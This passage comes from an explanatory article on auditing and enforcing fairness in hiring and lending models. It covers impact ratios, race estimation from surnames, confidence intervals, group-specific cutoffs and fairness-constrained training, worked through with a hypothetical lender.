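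The ratio of means is the weakest of these measures because it depends on where the scale starts. If the lender multiplied its scores by 1,000 and then added 1,000, the means would be 1,700 and 1,600, and the ratio would rise from 0.86 to 0.94 without any change in the ranking. Personnel psychologists instead use the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between the means by the typical spread of scores within a group. For the lender, this is 0.10 / 0.20, or about half a standard deviation, on either scale. It still doesn't reflect differences in spread between groups. If two groups have the same mean but one has more very high and very low scores, that group will get most of the places when the employer takes only the top few.

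Filippi and colleagues tested the measures on ten models from a recruitment company, with scores for 77,460 candidates, and checked each model for sex and for ethnicity. The company used a cutoff of 50 out of 100. In 4 of the 20 cases, at least one group got a different verdict at the median than at the company's cutoff. In three of those four, a group's ratio was below 0.80 at the company's cutoff but not at the median. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff.

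An average over all selection rates can mislead too, since it includes rates that no employer would use. Filippi and colleagues therefore let the auditor give more weight to likely rates, and they advise using the real cutoff whenever there is one. For a ranked list, an auditor can compare the groups' shares of the first 10, 20 or 50 places, depending on how far down recruiters read.

### Who counts as an applicant

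A model's impact ratio depends on which people it is measured on. Raghavan and Kim point out that the same model might pass in New York and fail in Atlanta, or pass in New York now and fail there in a few years. They also describe a tool that searches a jobs website and recommends ten people to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and the company can choose whichever gives the best ratio.

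Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, auditors at Eticas.ai, found in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that Local Law 144 leaves the choice of data almost entirely open. The breakdown of candidates in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They recommend that the law require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city.

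### Estimating race from names and addresses

A lender may not know each applicant's group. US credit law generally bars lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Lenders and regulators have therefore relied on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates each person's race from their surname and address. Federal regulators used it in a $98 million action against a large car-loan company.

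BISG starts with the share of each group in the population. It multiplies this by how common the surname is in that group, and by the share of the group that lives in the person's neighbourhood. Dividing each result by the total gives probabilities that add up to one:

Pr(group | surname, place) ∝ Pr(group) × Pr(surname | group) × Pr(place | group)

Suppose groups A and B are the same size. An applicant's surname is three times as common in B, but members of A are twice as likely to live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying the two relative likelihoods for each group gives 2 for A and 3 for B, so she has a 60% chance of belonging to B.

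BISG assumes that within a group, surname is unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails for broad categories. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) note that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a high income. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study by Argyle and Barber in which BISG misclassified 15.1% of Florida voters. Members of minorities in affluent areas were often misclassified as white, and they may be those most likely to get a loan.

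Even well-calibrated probabilities of group membership can give a badly wrong disparity, depending on how an analyst uses them. One common method assigns each person to the likeliest group and then compares the groups. Another splits each person between groups, so that someone with a 60% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.6 of a person in B and 0.4 in A. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why the first method tends to exaggerate gaps in lending and the second to shrink them.

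The lender's figures can illustrate both errors. Suppose 700 of A's applicants live in the richer East district and 300 in the West, while 300 of B's live in the East and 700 in the West. The lender approves 76% of A and 64% of B in the East, and 56% of A and 44% of B in the West. These rates produce the same totals as before, 700 approvals for A and 500 for B. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's group sees only that the lender approved 72.4% of applicants in the East and 47.6% in the West.

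| Method | Estimated rate in A | Estimated rate in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 70.0% | 50.0% | 0.71 |
| Assign everyone in the East to A and everyone in the West to B | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.66 |
| Split each person 70/30 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 0.85 |

Assigning people outright mixes up group and district, so the whole difference between rich and poor districts looks like a difference between A and B. Splitting people treats the A and B applicants in each district as if the lender approved them at the same rate, which hides the 12-point gap between neighbours. The lender would then appear to meet a threshold of 0.80.

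Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. The first method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the second understated them. Analysts sometimes try to improve the first method by keeping only people whose group is nearly certain. When Chen and colleagues raised the required probability from 50% to 90%, they had to exclude 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%, and the overstatement grew.

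McCartan and colleagues offer a correction called BIRDiE, which uses surnames as a source of information separate from place. Imagine two sets of surnames. In the first, 70% of applicants belong to A, and in the second, 30% do. If the lender approves 70% of A and 50% of B whatever their surnames, the analyst will see approval rates of 64% and 56%. The true rates, *a* and *b*, must then satisfy two equations:

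0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = 64%

0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 56%

The only solution is *a* = 70% and *b* = 50%. With the same surnames, splitting people would have produced an estimated gap of only 3 points.

The correction assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area. It fails if a loan officer reacts to the name itself. Splitting people assumes instead that race makes no difference to the outcome once surname and place are known, and *ℓBISG* (2026) calls BIRDiE's assumption more credible in many cases. McCartan and colleagues tested both methods on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. White and Black voters differed by 54.6 percentage points in how often they registered as Democrats. Splitting people gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5.

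A related correction showed a similar benefit for credit data. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) tested it on partly simulated data based on mortgages in Los Angeles. It cut the typical error in the Black–white impact ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The original error was large enough to make a true ratio of 0.75 look like 0.85. Part of the improvement came from better starting estimates of the applicants' racial mix, adjusted for income.

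### European rules on sensitive data

European companies face a different obstacle because data-protection law generally bars them from processing special categories of personal data, including ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, without a specific legal ground. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, also addresses this problem. Under *Article 4a* of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process such data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

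The conditions are demanding. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. It must also limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The law extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A European lender can therefore measure its impact ratio by ethnicity, but it needs a written reason for each category of data. Because the data must be deleted, an auditor who wants to repeat the test a year later may have to collect it again.

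### Small groups and many comparisons

Overall results for A and B can hide a worse result for part of a group. Suppose half of each group are women, and the lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women in A, but 40% of men and 60% of women in B. Men and women overall have the same selection rate, 60%, so a check by sex shows no difference. A check by group gives the usual ratio of 0.71. Only a check of the four combinations of group and sex shows that men in B have half the selection rate of men in A.

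Dividing people into more categories leaves fewer in each one. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, both auditors, want the city to abolish this exemption because, they say, auditors use it to drop whole communities. In New York's 2020 census figures, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders fall far below 2%, and women and men of two or more races, counted separately, fall slightly below it, at 1.8% and 1.6%. But a ratio based on a dozen people would mean very little, so a better rule would require auditors to publish the counts for every group and combine several years of data before judging the smallest ones. BISG doesn't help here because, according to *STRATA*, it misses 99% of people in the "Other" category.

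Dividing people into many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Eight racial categories and two sexes make 16 groups, or 15 comparisons with the most successful one. If a model treated everyone alike and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one gap that was statistically significant at the 5% level. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons, *z* would have to exceed 2.9 instead of 1.96, which makes a real gap in a small group even harder to detect.

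The four-fifths rule is also less reliable with many groups because it divides by the highest observed rate, which is partly luck. If all 16 cells had 30 people and a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 66% and the lowest about 34%. The impact ratio would then be close to 0.5 even though the true rates were equal. An auditor can limit this problem by choosing a few main comparisons in advance and using the rest to look for possible problems that need more data.

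### Outcomes for refused applicants

To calculate its true-positive rates, the lender has to estimate how many of the 300 people it refused in A and the 500 it refused in B would have repaid. If it assumed nothing about them, the ratio of true-positive rates could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.53.

Raghavan and Kim suggest measuring such things before the model goes into use, when the developer has past cases with known outcomes. Those cases are usually people whom an earlier process hired or approved, so this helps less than it seems to. The lender estimated the ratio at 0.798 from its scores, which imply that 43% of the people it refused in A and 42% of those in B would have repaid. But it has not recently lent to anyone in those score bands. The ratio would be 0.74 if the true figure for B were 52%, and 0.87 if it were 32%.

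The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Lending to 100 of the 300 people in B's third band would lose about 50 on average, a tenth of the lender's total profit, and would let it estimate that band's repayment rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. About 50 of the borrowers would default. Records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders are cheaper, but the applicants who found a loan elsewhere may have been the safer ones.

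### A test protocol

The following steps deal with most of these problems.

1. Before looking at any results, write down the metric, groups, population, form of comparison, number and consequence, together with the few comparisons that will decide the outcome.
2. Use all real applicants from the most recent full year in the place where the model operates, including anyone turned away by an earlier screening step.
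3. Use self-reported group data where the law allows it. Otherwise estimate the groups by two methods with different assumptions, and report both results.
4. Report the number of people behind every rate. Repeat the calculation with a slightly higher and a slightly lower decision cutoff.
5. For metrics that need outcomes, state what the test assumes about refused applicants and show how the result changes if the assumption is wrong.
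6. Check accuracy and calibration within each group, as Raghavan and Kim recommend, so that a useless model cannot pass.
7. Calculate a 95% interval for each ratio, and compare the whole interval with the threshold.

An interval shows which values of the true ratio are reasonably consistent with the data. For a ratio of two rates, a standard approximation divides and multiplies the ratio by the same factor:

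factor = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − rate in A) / (approvals in A) + (1 − rate in B) / (approvals in B)])

For true-positive rates, the formula includes only approvals of people who would repay. The model meets the threshold if the whole interval lies above 0.80 and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval contains 0.80, the result is inconclusive, and the policy should specify in advance whether the company will collect more data or treat the model as having failed.

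| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval | Result against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates of 70% and 50%, 1,000 per group | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.77 | fails |
| Selection rates of 70% and 50%, 20 per group | 0.71 | 0.42 to 1.21 | unsettled |
| Selection rates of 60% and 58%, 10,000 per group | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 | meets |
| The lender's true-positive rates, 81.4% and 65.0% | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | unsettled |

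These intervals cover only chance variation in who applied. They don't include errors in BISG or in the guesses about refused applicants, so the real uncertainty in the last row is greater.

The lender had planned to approve two more people from B's third band, which would lift its ratio just over 0.80 but leave the interval almost unchanged. To bring the whole interval above 0.80, it would have to approve about 27 more creditworthy people in B. At present that would take about 54 extra loans from the third band, at an expected loss of 27.

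## Meet the threshold by moving decision cutoffs

The lender's ratio of true-positive rates is already almost 0.80, but its impact ratio, which matters if the loans are mortgages, is only 0.714. The simplest way to raise the impact ratio is to keep the same model and change the score cutoffs for approving a loan. This method, which researchers call post-processing, requires no retraining, so the lender could use it even with a model that it bought from a vendor and cannot inspect.

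Moving the cutoffs doesn't change what the scores mean, but two applicants with the same score may get different decisions if they belong to different groups. US law forbids this in some settings, including hiring.

### A cutoff for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to adjust cutoffs while keeping the expected loss from wrong decisions as low as possible. The method uses past cases for which the company knows the score, the group and the outcome. For equal opportunity, it works as follows.

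1. For each group, calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates at every possible cutoff. A plot of one against the other is called an ROC curve.
2. Pick a target true-positive rate, and find the cutoff that produces it in each group.
3. Calculate the total profit at those cutoffs.
4. Repeat for other targets, and keep the most profitable one.

With finely graded scores, one fixed cutoff per group is enough. The hypothetical lender has only four scores, so it would have to choose at random whom to approve within a band. The most profitable target is 65%, B's current rate. The lender would change nothing in B and refuse 164 of the 300 people in A's second band, reducing its profit from 480 to about 464. Raising B to A's rate of 81.4% would require approving 197 more people in B's third band and would reduce the profit to 381.

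Equalized odds is harder to reach because the false-positive rates must match too. Each cutoff gives a group one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate, and there may be no useful pair that both groups can reach. Hardt and colleagues solve this by having the company approve everyone above an upper cutoff, refuse everyone below a lower one, and decide at random, with a set probability, in between. The randomness makes decisions less accurate for the group that the model predicts better, so that its rates match those of the other group.

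The lender's best common target is again B's present position, with a true-positive rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 27.5%. At that false-positive rate, the lender could approve 65.6% of A's repayers, slightly more than B's 65%. To match B exactly, it could approve everyone in A's top band, 131 of the 300 people in the second and 6 of the 200 in the third. Those six people each have a 50% chance of default, but they would get loans while 169 less risky people in the second band were refused. The profit would be 460.

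Hardt and colleagues estimated how much each metric would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. They assumed the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| A separate profit-maximizing cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
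| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender has to classify every group as inaccurately as the group it predicts worst. The percentages are illustrative because a "default" in these data meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues argue that their metrics shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the company, which then has a reason to collect better data. This is only partly true of the hypothetical lender, which gives up 16 in profit under exact equal opportunity, while about 115 people in A who would have repaid lose their loans. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting cutoffs only when a company can no longer improve its data.

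### Three ways to reach an impact ratio of 0.80

A threshold of 0.80 is less strict than exact equality. The lender can meet it by lending more in group B, lending less in group A, or changing the rule for everyone.

| | Present policy | Approve 60 from B's third band | Refuse 75 from A's second band | Approve 43% of the third band in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates in A and B | 70.0%, 50.0% | 70.0%, 56.0% | 62.5%, 50.0% | 78.6%, 62.9% |
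| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ratio of true-positive rates | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Loans repaid | 960 | 990 | 907.5 | 1,067 |
| Loans in default | 240 | 270 | 217.5 | 347 |
| Profit | 480 | 450 | 472.5 | 373 |

Refusing 75 people in A is the cheapest of the three options, because each refusal gives up an expected profit of 0.1, whereas each extra loan in B loses 0.5. A lender that cared only about profit would therefore level down. Nobody in B would gain a loan, and about 52 people in A who would have repaid would be refused. An auditor who saw only the ratio could not tell this policy from the one that makes 60 more loans in B.

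The lender's incentive to level down depends on the sizes of the groups. If B had 100 applicants instead of 1,000, the lender could reach 0.80 with six extra loans, at a cost of 3, while levelling down would still cost 7.5. With these scores, levelling down is cheaper whenever B has more than a quarter as many applicants as A. The risk of levelling down is therefore greatest when the groups are similar in size, as men and women often are. With finely graded scores, the most profitable solution would usually combine extra loans to B with some levelling down, because approving the first few people below a break-even cutoff, or refusing the first few above it, costs almost nothing.

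Approving 60 more people in B reduces profit by 30, or about 6%. Half of them would repay and half would default, so whether the policy helps B depends on how much a default hurts the borrower, which the impact ratio doesn't measure. The lender would need about 98 extra loans, at a cost of 49, to raise the whole 95% interval for the ratio above 0.80.

Using the same rule for both groups treats equal scores equally, but it costs the lender 107. The lender has to make 214 extra loans, and 107 more borrowers default. Of the extra loans, 86 go to A, which raises the rate that B has to reach. This is still the cheapest way to reach 0.80 with these scores if the lender may not consider group membership.

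A rule-maker who wants more loans for B can also require that no group's selection rate fall below its current level. The lender would then choose to make the 60 extra loans.

### What the constraints cost in practice

Estimates of the loss in real data range from almost nothing to substantial. One of the higher estimates comes from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, in which Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They built a model of violent reoffending that did not use race, and assumed that judges would detain the riskiest 30% of defendants. With one cutoff for everyone, judges would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones.

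The researchers then found the cutoffs that prevented the most violent crime under each of three constraints, while still detaining 30% overall. They proved that the best rule under equal detention rates or equal false-positive rates uses a separate cutoff for each group.

| Constraint | Detainees whom the single cutoff would have released | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
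|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a very different conclusion. They studied four programmes that could help or inspect only a fixed number of cases:

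- mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
- help for 1,000 teachers' funding requests on the website DonorsChoose, a hypothetical programme tested on public data

The unadjusted models had much higher true-positive rates for some groups than for others. In the jail project, the rate for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues chose the number of places for each group that would equalize true-positive rates in one period, then tested those numbers on people from a later period. The disparities shrank sharply, and precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four tasks. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the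 jail data, were less stable.

The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. If the lender had money for exactly 1,200 loans, it could reach an impact ratio of 0.80 by moving 33 loans from A's second band to B's third. Precision would fall only from 80.0% to 79.4%, which Rodolfa and colleagues would call negligible, but profit would fall by 4%. The Broward estimate also looks smaller when expressed as precision. If 300 of every 1,000 defendants are detained and a tenth of those released would commit a violent crime, a 9% rise means about six more crimes, or two percentage points of precision among those detained. A small change in precision can still mean serious harm, in this case to the victims of six more violent crimes.

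The choice of metric also matters. Rodolfa and colleagues equalized true-positive rates, which in the credit-score study also reduced performance much less than demographic parity did. They suggest two further reasons for their result, though they did not fully test either. Their programmes selected few people, so there were many true cases just above and just below each cutoff, and swapping them between groups barely reduced precision. Their models may also have predicted about equally well in each group. The jail data offer some evidence against the first explanation, because precision did not drop much at any list size the researchers tried.

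These results suggest that a large loss of performance is less likely in similar programmes, but a company should still estimate its own. It can set the cutoffs on data from one period and test them on the next, as Rodolfa and colleagues did, and it should report the loss in loans, crimes or missed patients as well as in precision.

### One cutoff and a fixed number of places

Rodolfa and colleagues could choose how many places went to each group. An institution that has to use one cutoff for everyone has almost no choice of cutoff once the number of places is fixed. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested a single-cutoff rule on three data sets. Their program scores each cutoff by its missed cases, false alarms and gap in true-positive rates, using weights the institution sets. It then uses either the best-scoring cutoff or the one that exactly fills the available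 places, whichever is stricter.

The number of places determined the final cutoff in more than 80% of the combinations Singh and colleagues tried. When a programme could take 25% of people, the rule found between 41% and 70% of the true cases, depending on the data. They conclude that institutions must put capacity ahead of fairness goals. But this result follows largely from the rule's design. The rule always takes the stricter cutoff, so a higher weight on fairness can change the outcome only by leaving places empty. They acknowledge that separate cutoffs would give better trade-offs, but chose a single one because of the legal limits. An institution in this position has to reduce the disparity by improving the scores or adding places.

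### What happens to borrowers afterwards

Estimates of cost usually stop at the decision, but a loan can change the borrower's future. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A refusal leaves the score unchanged. If a borrower repays with probability *p*, the expected change is:

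75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. As a lender approves more of a group, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average score therefore rises at first and then falls. If the lender approves enough applicants, the average ends up lower than if nobody had received a loan.

The hypothetical lender's own cutoff is also two-thirds, so a loan to anyone below it lowers that borrower's expected credit score. The lender's present policy raises the average score of B's 1,000 applicants by 12.75 points. Making 60 more loans to applicants in the third band would reduce that gain to 10.5 points, and using the same rule for both groups would reduce it to 7.9. Levelling down, which takes loans away from A, would leave it at 12.75. By this measure, lending more to B is worse for B than levelling down. But the measure counts only credit scores,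 not the value of the home or car that the loan paid for.

Real lenders are often more cautious than is best for their borrowers, because a default costs the lender the whole loan while repayment earns only interest. Liu and colleagues prove that if the lender has proportionally more to lose from a default than the borrower does, maximizing profit never lowers a group's average score. The lender may still refuse many people who would have benefited, and a fairness constraint can then help them. The constraint becomes harmful when it pushes lending too far. This is more likely if the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses less profit by relaxing that group's cutoff than by refusing profitable customers in the large group.

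On the same 2003 credit scores, with Black applicants making up 18% of the population, the effect depended on how much a default cost the lender. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black applicants' average score, but equal opportunity did not. At ten times, neither constraint lowered it. Equal opportunity can still reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group already has the higher true-positive rate.

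The harm also depends on the scores being accurate. If a lender underestimates how well a group repays, it lends that group too little, and a constraint is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. The lender would need a reliable estimate of how loans affect borrowers, but they assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points in their simulation.

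*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) follows that suggestion by training a model to be as accurate as possible within limits on delayed impact. To use this method, the company has to measure what happened to people after earlier decisions, which takes longer than counting approvals.

In a newer reply, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider the lender's future as well as the borrower's. They assume that the same people apply again after their scores have changed. An applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If that person repays, the next loan may be profitable, and if they don't, the lender can refuse their next application. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore reduce the lender's later losses.

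In their simulations on the 2003 data, some fairer policies were at least as good as the profit-maximizing one for both the lender and the worse-off group in the second round. For example, when repayment raised scores by 75 points, the lender could lower its cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to 580. These policies aimed to help the worse-off group and lowered no group's approval rate. When the aim was instead to equalize refusal rates, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to as much as 700, and the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

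These results depend on some favourable assumptions. The comparison counts only the second round, so it leaves out the cost of the first loans. A refusal also lowered scores by 50 points, which makes lending look better than it does in Liu and colleagues' model. The lender would struggle to recover its costs, because a loan to a borrower in the third band loses 0.5, and a borrower who repaid and moved up one band would earn it only 0.1 on the next loan.

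Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's accuracy can improve because borrowers become worse off. In one simulation, borrowers who defaulted lost so much credit standing that the lender was right to refuse them more often. A lender that tracks only accuracy would see this as an improvement, so it should also track its borrowers' scores and defaults.

### Whether to leave the prediction alone

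Policymakers may not need to change a model if moving the cutoffs can produce whatever balance between groups they want. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* by separating a model's predictions from the rule that turns them into decisions. They imagine a planner who cares about good outcomes and gives extra weight to those of a disadvantaged group. The planner would train the most accurate model possible, using every available characteristic, including group membership, and then set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. A stronger preference for equality would change the cutoffs but not the training.

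The reasoning is that discarding information cannot help someone who is free to choose how to use it, even if the records are biased. An employer who knows that supervisors underrate Black workers can still learn from the supervisors' reviews and correct for the bias.

Private companies may not share the planner's aims, and some may want to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues therefore limit their advice to cases where companies fully disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. A regulator could then see which characteristics predict the outcome, and require companies with the same predictions to make the same decisions. Without disclosure, a company could choose characteristics that screen out a group and claim that they predict performance, so it still makes sense to limit which characteristics companies may use.

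Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what to predict. They cite a health-care tool that produced large racial disparities because its developers trained it to predict the cost of care instead of patients' health. No choice of cutoff would have settled which of the two to predict. For private companies, they further assume that people with the same characteristics perform equally well on average whatever their group, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination.

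In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) see an opportunity for rules that apply after a model is trained but before anyone uses it. Rules about training can be rigid, and rules about results after deployment can be blunt. Before deployment, a regulator could test different cutoffs and see whether a company planned to reach 0.80 by lending more or lending less.

The planner's solution requires a separate cutoff for each group. Where the law forbids separate cutoffs, the case for leaving the training unchanged is much weaker. The hypothetical lender would have to give up 107 in profit to reach 0.80 with its present scores, so it would have good reason to look for a model that ranks B's creditworthy applicants higher.

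## Train a model under a fairness constraint

A new model might let the lender apply one rule to both groups and reach an impact ratio of 0.80 while losing less than 107 in profit. Training sets the weight of each item in an applicant's file. A developer can add the fairness threshold during training, so that the learning algorithm searches for the most accurate model that meets it.

### The constrained problem

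Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error on past cases. Constrained training adds a condition:

minimize prediction error, subject to disparity ≤ ε

The disparity can be a gap in selection rates, true-positive rates or another metric, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept.

A ratio rule such as 0.80 fits this form in the multiplied-out version that Khatti and colleagues use. For the lender, the condition is:

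0.8 × (selection rate in A) − (selection rate in B) ≤ 0

The left side is linear, so each approval changes it by a fixed amount. With 1,000 applicants in each group, an approval in A adds 0.08 percentage points and an approval in B subtracts 0.1. The left side is now 0.8 × 70 − 50, a shortfall of 6 points.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows that demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds fit this linear form. Predictive parity and calibration do not, because they compare people who received the same decision or score from the model, and who those people are changes when the model changes.

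A lender that refuses everyone would also satisfy the linear condition, because both selection rates would be zero.

### The price of one more point

An algorithm can deal with the condition by charging for any shortfall. The lender would count lost profit instead of prediction errors, since a default costs it more than a missed customer:

minimize (lost profit) + λ × (shortfall in points)

The charge λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. If it is too low, the lender makes more profit by paying it than by removing the shortfall, so the algorithm adjusts λ until the best model just meets the condition. At that point, λ equals the profit the lender gives up to remove one more point of shortfall.

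The lender's three ways of reaching 0.80 with its present scores have very different prices.

| Policy | Profit lost | Points of shortfall removed | Price per point (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 75 people in A's second band | 7.5 | 6 | 1.25 |
| Approve 60 people in B's third band | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Approve 43% of the third band in both groups | 107 | 6 | 17.9 |

With finely graded scores, the price would start near zero and rise with each point.

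A penalty with a fixed weight uses the same formula, but the developer chooses λ in advance and accepts whatever disparity results. Suppose the lender has to use one rule for both groups. With a penalty of 15 per point, it would keep its ratio of 0.714, because it would lose 17.9 by removing a point. With a penalty of 20, it would reach 0.80. The developer would have to try both penalties to find this out. With a hard constraint, the developer specifies 0.80 and the algorithm finds the λ needed to reach it.

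A hard constraint and a penalty are closely related. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness Constraints* that a developer can rewrite the paper's constrained problem as a penalized one, with the multipliers as the weights. In practice, the two methods differ in tuning. In Khatti and colleagues' experiments on law-school data, strengthening a penalty did not always shrink the disparity, but a hard constraint produced the ratio they asked for.

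Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found a smaller difference between penalties and hard constraints. They predicted incomes in Virginia while limiting how far the average loss, a smooth measure of prediction error, could differ among five marital-status groups. A well-tuned penalty did about as well as the constrained methods, but finding the right penalty weight took extra runs, and the results were sensitive to that weight. The main argument for a hard constraint is therefore that its results are easier to predict and to explain to a regulator.

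### Why selection rates are hard to optimize

Most learning algorithms improve a model in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates which small change in the model's weights would reduce the error fastest. This works because the usual measures of error change smoothly with the weights.

Selection rates change in jumps as a model's scores change. If an applicant scores 0.60 and the cutoff is two-thirds, raising the score to 0.61 leaves the decision and the selection rate unchanged. When the score crosses the cutoff, the rate jumps by a tenth of a point. Where the rate is flat, the algorithm can't determine which change would help.

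### The covariance proxy

Zafar and colleagues replace the selection rate with something smoother. Their proxy is the covariance between a person's group and that person's distance from the cutoff:

covariance = average of (*z* − average *z*) × (distance from the cutoff)

Here *z* is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and the distance is positive for people above the cutoff and negative for those below it. The developer requires the covariance to stay between −*c* and *c*. For common models such as logistic regression, this gives a convex problem, so any local minimum the algorithm finds is also a global minimum. The method requires group membership only during training.

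Khatti and colleagues prove that the covariance proxy is proportional to the difference between the groups' average signed distances from the cutoff. This makes the proxy weak, because an average does not determine how many people are above the cutoff. Suppose 70% of group A are one unit above it and 30% are one unit below, while half of group B are 1.8 units above and half are one unit below. Both averages are 0.4, so the covariance is zero, but the selection rates are 70% and 50%.

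In tests on income and bank-marketing data, Zafar and colleagues found that a lower covariance went with a higher impact ratio. They acknowledge that this link is only empirical. No formula converts a threshold of 0.80 into a value of *c*, so the developer has to try several values and measure the impact ratio each time.

On the bank data, the constrained models also levelled down, equalizing selection rates only by rejecting people in the better-off group whom the original model had accepted, because this reduced accuracy the least. Zafar and colleagues therefore offer a second version that minimizes the covariance while allowing the loss to rise by no more than a set percentage. The developer can also protect particular people from losing an approval, but this made the model less accurate at the same impact ratio.

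Other proxies can fail in the same way. In a second experiment, on incomes in Oklahoma, Kliachkin and colleagues limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The algorithm that met this limit most closely did not narrow the gap in selection rates, which was about 21 percentage points on new data, compared with 20 for a model with no constraint.

### Reweighting and retraining

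Agarwal and colleagues avoid the smoothness problem by turning constrained training into a series of ordinary training runs. They describe their algorithm as a game between two players, one that sets the penalties for violating the fairness conditions and one that trains models. For the lender, it would work as follows.

1. The first player sets a price for each condition.
2. The program converts the prices into a charge or credit for each past applicant. At 10 per point, approving someone in A costs an extra 0.8, and approving someone in B earns an extra 1.
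3. The second player trains an ordinary classifier with these amounts included. They change how much each past case counts, and can even reverse its label.
4. The first player measures the new disparities, raises the price of any condition that the models violate, and lowers the price of any that they meet with room to spare.
5. The players repeat these steps until neither could gain much by changing its choice. The final classifier is a mixture of all the models from step 3.

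For each applicant, the program picks one model from the mixture at random. The lender's scores show why it needs a mixture. If the models use only the score bands, the second player chooses a model that refuses the whole third band when the penalty is just below 17.9, and one that approves the whole band when it is just above. Neither model gives a ratio of exactly 0.80, but using the approving model 43% of the time does.

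A lender may not want to tell a customer that the decision depended on a random draw. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version without the draw, which tries a grid of penalties for violating the constraint and keeps a single model. Because the lender's scores are coarse, it would then have to approve the whole third band, which would raise the ratio to 0.89 but cost 250 instead of 107. The grid also becomes impractical with many groups. With four groups, it needs three dimensions under demographic parity and six under equalized odds.

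The method works with any classifier that accepts weighted examples. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on four data sets, covering American incomes, COMPAS, bar examinations and Dutch occupations. It generally matched or beat the older methods, including the cutoff adjustments of Hardt and colleagues, which removed nearly all the disparity but sometimes caused more errors. On every data set except the Dutch one, most of the methods greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

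### Smooth curves close to the jump

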